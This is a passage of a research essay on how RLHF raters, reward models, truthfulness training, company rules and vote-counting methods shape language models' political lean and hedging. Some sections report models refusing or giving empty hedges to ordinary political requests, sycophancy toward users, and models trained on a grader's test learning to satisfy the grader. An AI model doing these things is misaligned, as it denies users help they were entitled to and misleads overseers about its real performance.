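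To calculate their match score, they find the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the options to turn one distribution into the other. They divide this by the largest possible number of steps and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

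| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matches every group worse than the base model does. It became relatively closer to liberals and high earners only because its match with them fell least. The match fell for every group mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no real group is that united. The earlier arithmetic predicts this when the penalty for leaving the reference model is small, because training then turns a modest majority into near-certainty.

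The same sharpening can change which group a model seems to resemble, even if its most common answer stays the same. Suppose 85% of one group and 60% of another choose "yes". A base model that outputs "yes" 60% of the time matches the second group perfectly and scores 0.75 with the first. If training raises the model's rate to 100%, it scores 0.85 with the first group and 0.60 with the second, so it appears to have switched groups only because it gives the same answer more often. If liberal and well-educated Americans tend to answer more uniformly than others, this could explain some of the shift in the table.

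Raters' political leanings probably aren't the whole explanation. When Santurkar and colleagues compared models with each group's most common answers on contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to those of liberals and moderates, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. On religion, though, it was closer to conservatives.

The link to raters is weaker. The researchers noted that the groups the tuned models matched best resembled the InstructGPT labellers, who were mostly young and well educated. They also noted that the labeller panel included no one over 65, a group all the models matched poorly. But they warned that their results couldn't identify the raters behind OpenAI's production models, because OpenAI had not made its production data or raters public. The InstructGPT survey did not cover politics, and it is not obvious why graduates in Manila or Dhaka would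 pull a model towards the views of Americans who earn over $100,000. OpenAI also changed more than the feedback in the two years between the models.

Santurkar and colleagues say that AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, and it still matched moderates best. But it did shift slightly toward liberals, as OpenAI's did. The original model matched conservatives better than liberals by 0.014, and the tuned version matched liberals better by 0.008. That shift of 0.022 is more than half the size of OpenAI's, which was 0.037.

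Later studies by Aldahoul and colleagues and by Faulborn and colleagues found the same leftward shift, but fine-tuning examples and left-leaning training text could explain much of it. The raters' politics is therefore one of several possible causes, and the 2023 study didn't isolate its effect.

### Which opinions do reward models favour?

A reward model should show the raters' influence more directly than a finished chatbot, because it learns from their choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models in 2024. Elle gave each model a survey question with one of the possible answers, recorded the reward, and repeated this for every answer. A standard formula then turned the rewards into shares that add up to 100%:

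share of answer a = exp(reward of a) / sum of exp(reward) over all the answers

Elle compared these shares with the answers of the same 60 American groups, using 493 questions from the set that Santurkar and colleagues assembled. Because a reward model scores text rather than writing it, the comparison avoids refusals and hedging.

The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and those who chose "other" as their party also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the one in OpenAI's tuned models and much closer to that of the base models of 2023. If raters' politics had made these reward models liberal, liberals should have ranked near the top.

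The reward models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall. Their scores against PRISM participants ranged from 0.732 for Peking University's Beaver to 0.930 for a model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. The models were more alike in which groups they matched better. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67 over all groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for levels of education and 0.45 for regions. The main finding, about less-educated Southerners, is therefore among the less consistent across models.

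A weakness in the method could explain much of this. Preference training fixes the order of the rewards and the gaps between them, but the size of those gaps varies between reward models. Scores of 0.2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" convert to shares of 55% and 45%, while scores of 4 and 0 convert to 98% and 2%. Both reward models score "yes" higher, but compared with a group that splits 60/40 in favor of "yes", the first has a match score of 0.95 and the second 0.62. A reward model with small gaps will resemble whichever groups have the most evenly divided opinions, regardless of which answers it scores higher.

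Bare survey answers are also unlike the full replies that reward models learn to judge, so the differences between their scores may be small and fairly arbitrary. Elle found that changing the format did not affect the ranking of answers, but tested this on only one question. The results are therefore better evidence that reward models don't simply copy liberal raters than that the models favour Southerners. A fairer test would score full replies that argue for different positions in equally good prose.

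### When a model does the rating

Two of the seven reward models, UltraRM and Starling, come from projects that used AI feedback. UltraRM's main dataset, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's scores for other models' answers. Many developers of open models train on such data because it costs much less than paying people to rate answers.

AI feedback can pass a political lean from one model to another without any human votes. Suppose the labelling model prefers the left-leaning answer in 70% of the pairs where the two answers differ politically. Those labels have the same effect on the reward model as votes from a human panel that is 70% left-leaning. The reward model fits a reward gap of about 0.85 between the two answers, and with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer by about 4,800. The new model can then write examples or label answers for the next one. This could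 help explain why competing companies' models give such similar answers, since developers who use the same few labelling models would pick up the same lean.

Written principles only partly limit this. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that in constitutional AI the designers choose the principles, but the meaning of a word such as "harmful" depends on the labelling model and the text it was trained on. If that text leans left, the labels can lean left too, even under an apparently neutral rule.

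How much political lean models pick up this way is uncertain. A model that writes left-leaning answers doesn't necessarily rate them higher when it judges, and its labels can pass on a lean only when the two answers differ politically, which is rare in UltraFeedback. The evidence for imitation is stronger, since models quickly picked up the stances of the OpenAI-written answers in WildChat and Alpaca.

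### Whose standard should a rater apply?

Even a politically balanced panel may not vote according to its own politics. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about something else (such as what the community finds offensive), and deciding with authority because they represent the public. Voting theory fits the third role best. If raters are trying to reproduce the designers' view, their median is an estimate of what the company wants.

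OpenAI's early work mostly fits the first role. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers", because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne recounts that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement on those judgments. The researchers also kept a chat channel for hard cases, through which their own views could influence the ratings.

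Coyne argues that most instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to use. InstructGPT's labellers had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but they could judge this by company policy, their own values or the community's. Raters will choose different standards, and Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why they agree so little.

Raters who are unsure may choose the answer they think their employer wants. In the example with equal thirds, suppose the raters believe that a technology company prefers left-leaning answers. If about a third of the centrist and right-leaning raters vote that way to keep their jobs, left-leaning answers get 55% of the votes, although nobody's politics has changed. A demographic survey of the panel would not detect the shift.

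Labellers could equally guess that the company wants no opinions at all. OpenAI's form had them tick a box if an answer "expresses opinion" or "expresses moral judgment", and listed these boxes alongside ones for sexual content, violent content and harmful advice. A labeller could easily conclude that having an opinion was a fault. The instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations also suggested that labellers consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and few people want a customer assistant to give opinions on political questions such as abortion.

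One instruction seems to have had this effect. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, which led the labellers to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn the same preference. Hedging of this kind comes from the instructions and can occur even when raters agree. Instructions can also discourage hedging. Under the evaluation guidelines, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise instead of saying that the matter was unclear.

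### Ratings made up on the spot

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none on questions about values. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later, which suggested that they had no settled opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for it, based on whatever considerations come to mind.

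Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, where some participants had rated an identical exchange more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. One person rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. If so, the distance h, which measured how much a rater dislikes a hedge, can change even for one person.

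The researchers selected these cases for their large swings, so the cases show that such swings happen but not how common they are. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of that. In it, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

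The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

The 18.6% figure may combine two separate counts. In the paper's simulation, which repeatedly drew panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. The 17 flips would be about 11% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, and the two counts together would be close to 18.6%. The measure of consistency is also debatable. It treats raters as inconsistent if their scores vary about as much within a theme, such as privacy, as across random sets of requests. Someone who judged each request carefully on its details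 could fail that test, while someone who gave every privacy request the same high score would pass.

Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. A rater's politics, age and education predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't fix the problem by dropping one political camp, and filtering for consistency wouldn't obviously move a panel left or right. In PluriHarms, though, filtering would have made the panel stricter about harm.

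In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded choices between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also tested 15 language models as replacement judges. The models detected swaps mainly by matching text, so AI feedback doesn't clearly solve the problem.

The political outcome depends partly on whether made-up ratings are random or lean one way. Suppose raters with real views prefer the left-leaning answer to a hedge by 60 to 40, but half the panel has no view. If that half chooses at random, the left-leaning answer still wins, by 55 to 45. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model then gives the left-leaning answer 88% of the time, compared with 98% if every rater had a real view. But if the raters without a view all choose the hedge because the rating form makes opinions look like a fault, the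 hedge wins by 70 to 30.

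## Do truthfulness, harmlessness and company policy move models politically?

If a rating form implies that expressing an opinion is a fault, raters may reward hedging whatever their own politics. Developers also train models to tell the truth and avoid harm, and they write rules for handling political questions. These aims could move a model politically even if nobody rates its answers on political grounds.

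### Training on facts alone

Preference data usually reward helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so researchers can't easily trace a political lean to any one of them. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues isolated truthfulness by training reward models on facts instead of preferences (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024).

The researchers used four datasets. FEVER contains claims about people, places and things in Wikipedia, SciQ contains science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that models tend to answer falsely. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, a set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods. For each dataset, the researchers paired something true with something false and trained the model to score the true one higher. They started from Pythia base models of three sizes and trained each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset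 five times.

The test for political lean used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. The left-leaning statements earned higher average rewards in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. The 12 results aren't independent, because they share three base models and one set of test statements. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more convincingly.

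Fulay and colleagues scored the same statements with three existing reward models trained on preferences. All three leaned left, and the largest, UltraRM, leaned furthest. UltraRM learned from both human preference data and GPT-4's ratings, so its lean can't be traced to either one. Full statements are a fairer test than the bare survey answers that Elle used.

The lean varied a lot by topic. In the table, a negative figure means left-leaning statements earned higher rewards. Each figure is the paper's overall gap plus its adjustment for that topic. The columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

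| Topic | Models trained on preferences | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.23 on labour unions means a reward model would pick the left-leaning statement about 56% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same gap would still multiply the statement's odds by about 10 in the trained model.

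### Why would facts make a model lean left?

Fulay and colleagues searched the factual datasets for political content, using keywords and then checking the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, as was less than 1% of each of the other datasets. The political examples in SciQ included 35 about climate change. A separate check using GPT-3.5 also found little political content. They removed the political examples before training the models described above, and the lean remained.

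Removing obvious politics from training data may not keep a model neutral, because a small slant on one subject can spread to others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on dry, factually defensible answers to 200 economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Training on 100 answers that favoured country music also raised the model's extremity score on questions that probed hard-right views from 0.09 to 0.65.

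The experiment shows that defensible answers can move a model either way, depending on which facts they emphasise. It doesn't show that SciQ or FEVER has a hidden slant, because every answer in the experiment's own datasets leaned the same way by design.

Style could also produce a political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalize that wording and so score right-leaning statements lower. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the dataset of facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style probably explains that result. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models.

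A more likely source is what Pythia had already learned from its training text, the Pile, which contains more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. If left-leaning claims often appeared in writing that also got ordinary facts right, the base model could associate the two, and training for truth would then reward left-leaning claims as well. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents in training data focus on renewable energy and LGBTQ rights, while right-leaning ones focus on taxation and markets. The fact-trained models leaned left on the first two subjects and slightly right on taxation, which offers some support for this explanation. The explanation also fits the effect of size, since a larger model can learn more such associations.

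A November 2026 experiment shows that a model's internal representation of truth is only loosely tied to its politics. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements came from Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. They then applied the probes to 360 statements about disputed matters such as election integrity and climate change, after GPT-5-mini had predicted which side would endorse each statement.

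With no special instructions, the probes rated most of the liberal statements true. When a one-sentence prompt told the main test model, Llama 3.1 8B, to respond as a conservative Republican, the probes gave the typical liberal statement well below a 50% chance of being true. They mostly stayed as accurate on ordinary facts, although one of the three types dropped from 97% to 88%. The default lean therefore seems to depend more on the character the model is playing than on truthfulness in general. However, Llama had been post-trained, whereas Fulay and colleagues started from base models.

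Later training can also change how a poster's job affects whether a model believes a claim. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, showed models the same factual claim from posters with different jobs. The base version of OLMo 2 32B was slightly more inclined to believe a line cook than an executive, and supervised fine-tuning reversed this. The effect was unintended and smaller than one percentage point, and it appeared only in two models trained with the open Tülu 3 recipe.

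### Is there a real link between facts and the left?

On some subjects, one party's supporters make more false claims. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined Community Notes on X, where users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so a liberal majority of raters can't easily get a note published by themselves. Of 19,569 notes that met this standard, 70% were on posts by Republicans, although Democrats posted more overall. The Republican share was highest on health, at 82%, and lowest on the economy, at 64%.

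A truthful model would therefore correct Republicans more often than Democrats, at least on X in 2023 and 2024. It would also correct many Democrats, who wrote the other 30% of the posts. But posts on X aren't a sample of conservative policy positions. The same person may make a false claim about a vaccine and prefer lower taxes, and a fact-checker can settle only the vaccine claim.

The results by topic in the table also fit poorly with a real link between truth and left-leaning views. If the facts themselves moved the models left, the gap should be largest where experts agree most, which is surely on climate change. But the gap on labour unions was more than three times as large as the one on climate, and on the death penalty the fact-trained models preferred the conservative statements. The experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues is more compatible with a real link on climate, because Llama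 rarely denied that climate change is real even when answering as a conservative.

A better control would repeat the training by Fulay and colleagues with the true and false labels swapped. If learning to favour truth causes the lean, the swap should reverse it. If the lean stayed the same, fine-tuning itself would be the likelier cause. This is plausible because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarising changes a model's political scores. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found changes even after training on favourite sports teams, with no clear reason.

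Truthfulness probably accounts for some of the models' political lean on a few factual subjects. Associations in the training text better explain the rest, though nobody has tested this directly by changing that text.

### Hagendorff's argument from harmlessness

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff (2025) argues that a tendency to side with the left follows from the widely used aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless. In his account, harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, harassment and discrimination, which are central concerns of progressive ethics. Honesty means following the best evidence, and some factions on the right reject expert views on climate and vaccines.

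To support this, he cites studies in which liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and left-leaning governments tend to spend less on the military and reduce inequality more. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff concedes that this ethics is narrow, because alignment rules leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues conservatives also value. Models seem to share the imbalance. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave more weight than those Americans did to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, although the weights differed between companies.

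### Can a harmless model be conservative?

Conservatives make arguments about harm too. An opponent of abortion believes that it kills someone. A supporter of long prison sentences wants to protect the next victim, and an opponent of a higher minimum wage may worry about workers who would lose their jobs. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't specify which harms a model should count or how to compare them. It leads to the left's answer only if the developer has already adopted the left's view of who is harmed.

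Honesty has the same limit. An honest model must report evidence that higher minimum wages reduce employment as readily as evidence that they don't. Once it has done so, the remaining disagreement is about values, on which there is no expert consensus for it to follow.

Hagendorff's evidence about liberals and left-leaning governments supports the argument less than it seems to. Supporters' good scores on a personality test don't show that a policy is right. Judging governments by military spending and inequality also assumes much of the conclusion, since a conservative might have judged them by economic growth or deterrence instead.

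Experimental evidence also counts against the claim that the lean is inevitable. Kozlowski and colleagues built probes for morality from everyday cases, such as lying to a supervisor to get out of a shift. By default, the probes rated nearly all liberal positions on disputed moral issues acceptable, as Hagendorff would expect. When the model played a conservative, the probes gave the typical conservative position a 67% to 97% chance of being acceptable, depending on the type of probe, compared with 3% to 21% when the model played a liberal. Their accuracy on the everyday cases stayed high in both roles. Ordinary moral standards, at least as a language model represents them, are evidently compatible with either side's conclusions.

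Evidence from training data is mixed. One of the left-leaning preference-trained reward models was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. But Bhatia and colleagues found that training on that data hardly changed models' stances on abortion.

A weaker version of Hagendorff's argument still holds. If developers ask only for harm avoidance and fairness, and raters or labelling models apply those words as progressives tend to, the resulting model will probably lean left. But developers can write other values into their rules, and at least one has done so.

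### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should use neutral terms where it can, and should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. Anthropic applies these rules through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation in Anthropic's own app, and through reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views, which is close to what Hagendorff said alignment rules lacked.

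OpenAI's rules are in its *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises the relevant principle as objectivity by default, with the user in control. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, but a plain question about the minimum wage should get a balanced answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for loaded political questions. None of the listed changes is specifically about political opinions.

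Meta and xAI have presented neutrality as a correction to left-leaning models. Hagendorff quotes Meta's 2025 statement that leading models had historically leaned left and that Llama should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". He describes xAI's aim as making Grok an "anti-woke" alternative to other models. Google has relied partly on refusal, and in 2024 it restricted which election questions Gemini would answer.

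Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta agree on more than their marketing suggests. All three want a model that engages with political questions and sets out more than one view. If raters are treated as voters, the companies have chosen this hedged kind of answer before any votes are cast.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its principle into a test of about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged from each side. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asked about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user said the country was being invaded and asked why the military wasn't making the border safer.

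GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several views are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. The earlier scores were already low, with worst-case figures of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so the improvement is a few hundredths of a point. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. That asymmetry could come from a left lean, sycophancy towards liberal users, or differences in how the prompts were written.

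The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

The list of faults rewards a well-informed but noncommittal answer and penalises both opinions and refusals. The overall score doesn't show political direction, so a model that sometimes volunteered conservative opinions could score the same as one that volunteered liberal ones.

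### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Anthropic instead measures whether a model helps both sides equally well. Its test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

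| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Company's own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Company's own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Company's own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Company's own |

Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with instructions like Claude's, although Gemini had none and scored highest.

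Separate scores measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. The rates of acknowledging opposing views are far lower than those of two-sided answers in the Washington Post's test, probably because many of the requests here asked for one side's case.

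Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others. GPT-5 agreed with it on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Agreement between models shows consistency, but models with similar training could share the same blind spots. In an appendix, also titled *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only called the issue complex and never did what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down. Llama 4's score depended heavily on whether these empty hedges counted as fair.

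A model could also score 100% on this test and still lean left on surveys that make it choose a side, because most of the test measures whether it writes equally good essays for both sides on request.

### What a company can learn from its own test

These tests can show whether a model follows its developer's rules and whether a new version follows them better, but not whether the rules are neutral or whether the public would see the answers as fair. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents saw more slant in OpenAI's models than in any other company's. This is compatible with OpenAI's own finding, because the respondents judged which side an answer favoured, while OpenAI's grader looked for specific faults.

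A test also becomes less informative once developers train on it. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train models as well as test them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used the topics and task types of Anthropic's test to generate 3,240 new prompt pairs for training. A model trained this way may become fairer, or it may just learn to give answers that the grader scores highly.

OpenAI has since broadened its testing, though still against its own standard. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite that checks how well models follow the *Model Spec* as a whole, including its guidance on sensitive topics.

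### Pressure from the US government

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on applying these principles to contracts. The order covers only what the government buys, but companies have reason not to maintain a separate political character for officials.

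Fulay and colleagues' findings suggest that truthfulness and neutrality could conflict. If training for truth moves a model to the left, correcting that lean might make the model less accurate on subjects such as climate change. The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* raises a related worry, that neutrality rules could steer models towards conservative values in practice.

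OpenAI and Anthropic both published their tests within four months of the order. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes the trait about traditional values as a response to political demands. The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump's re-election, though it doesn't date each one. The cautious GPT-3.5 answers in WildChat are even older. Government pressure probably encouraged companies to measure and advertise neutrality, but it can't have started models' hedging.

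### Do models hedge because of policy or votes?

Company policy explains hedging better than rater votes do. Anthropic directly rewards balanced answers during training, whether or not raters prefer them. Its system prompt can also change how Claude handles politics without further training.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewarded a model for using an equally favourable tone towards both sides, as judged by other models. When this was the only reward, the model learned to hedge, refuse and present both sides instead of helping. Rewarding only equal helpfulness made it argue uncritically for whatever position the prompt requested. Only the two rewards together produced substantive answers with a balanced tone. Small changes in a developer's written aims can therefore make a model evasive, compliant or something in between, without any change in public opinion.

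Company policy may also explain why some companies' models hedge much more than others. This explanation is consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference optimisation on public data mostly made neutral answers rarer.

Raters' votes may still reinforce the effect of company policy. Hall found that people of all parties rate unslanted answers highly, so raters who saw a good two-sided answer might well choose it. Companies also convey their policy in raters' instructions, so some of those votes reflect what the company wanted. Separating raters' own preferences from company policy would require comparisons from the same people with and without instructions about neutrality, and companies haven't published any.

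Company policy explains much less of the left lean. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to favour a side, yet most of GPT-5.5's unrestricted answers in the LessWrong replication still leaned slightly left. A rule against taking sides can fairly easily stop a model from openly recommending one, but it is harder to apply to choices such as which argument comes first or which study gets more space. Associations from the training text can still show in those choices.

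## What happens when the raters or the voting rule are changed?

Companies' models differ in training text, raters and written rules all at once, so comparing finished models can't show how much each factor matters. An experiment can change one factor and hold the others fixed. If combining ratings determines a model's political position, then using different raters, or counting the same ratings differently, should change that position.

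### Ratings from liberals and from conservatives

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the same models after training on ratings from different groups. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then used DPO to train seven models on liberals' ratings and, separately, on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. They did the same for women and men, and for White and Black raters.

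The choice of rater group had small but consistent effects. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. Raters within each political camp also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

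The study didn't measure which side of a political issue a model takes, and all its prompts concerned gender. Conservatives had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so the two groups were applying different standards. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its standard may be closer to the liberals'. If so, a model could learn the conservatives' standard perfectly and still score lower.

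Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined ratings of the same answer. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

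On toxicity, the gap between averaging and majority voting is 0.071, twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating gives the model more data, which may explain some of that method's advantage. But averaging and majority voting both leave at most one label per answer, so the amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between them. It is unknown whether the counting rule also matters more than the raters' gender for political positions.

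One test used the PRISM ratings to train four small models, each on about 600 comparisons by raters from a single country (the US, Britain, Chile or Mexico). None of the models reliably moved closer to the answers of its raters' country on an international opinion survey. The training conversations were deliberately neutral, though, so the raters had no political answers to choose between.

### Rewards that favour one side

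Preference training has much larger political effects when the answers differ politically and the labels always favour the same side, as if the raters were unanimous. When the pro-immigration answer won every comparison in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with opposing answers, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's probability of supporting immigration by 53 percentage points. *PoliTune* (2024) similarly reports that DPO on right-leaning preference data moved Llama 3 8B to the right on the Political Compass Test.

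In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) changed the reward more gradually. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, including how far an answer argues a liberal case and how far it argues a conservative one. Their reward was a weighted sum of 89 of these criteria. To move a model right, they raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They picked the highest-scoring candidate answer to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

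The prompts, candidate answers and training procedure stayed the same, so differences between the trained models must come from the weights. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B all moved in the intended direction, even on political topics left out of training. The shifts covered about the same range as the existing models the researchers tested, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of it.

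The results from Gaebler and colleagues are strong evidence that the reward can determine a model's political lean. They are weaker evidence about the influence of raters, because the researchers set the political weights by hand. The researchers also generated candidate answers that differed in the qualities they wanted to adjust, whereas the answers in ordinary preference data seldom differ much in political stance.

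### A rule that follows the majority

Researchers can also keep the ratings and change how training counts them. In the five-rater example, with three raters at 1 and two at 6, Bradley-Terry training favours answer 3, although a majority prefers answer 1 to both 3 and 10.

Maximal lotteries would choose answer 1. The rule can be described as a game in which two players each choose an answer, or a random mix of answers, without seeing the other's choice. A randomly chosen rater then decides which answer is better. A maximal lottery is a mix that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent plays. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner), the best strategy is always to play it, so it gets a probability of 100%. If three answers beat one another in a perfectly balanced cycle, each gets a third.

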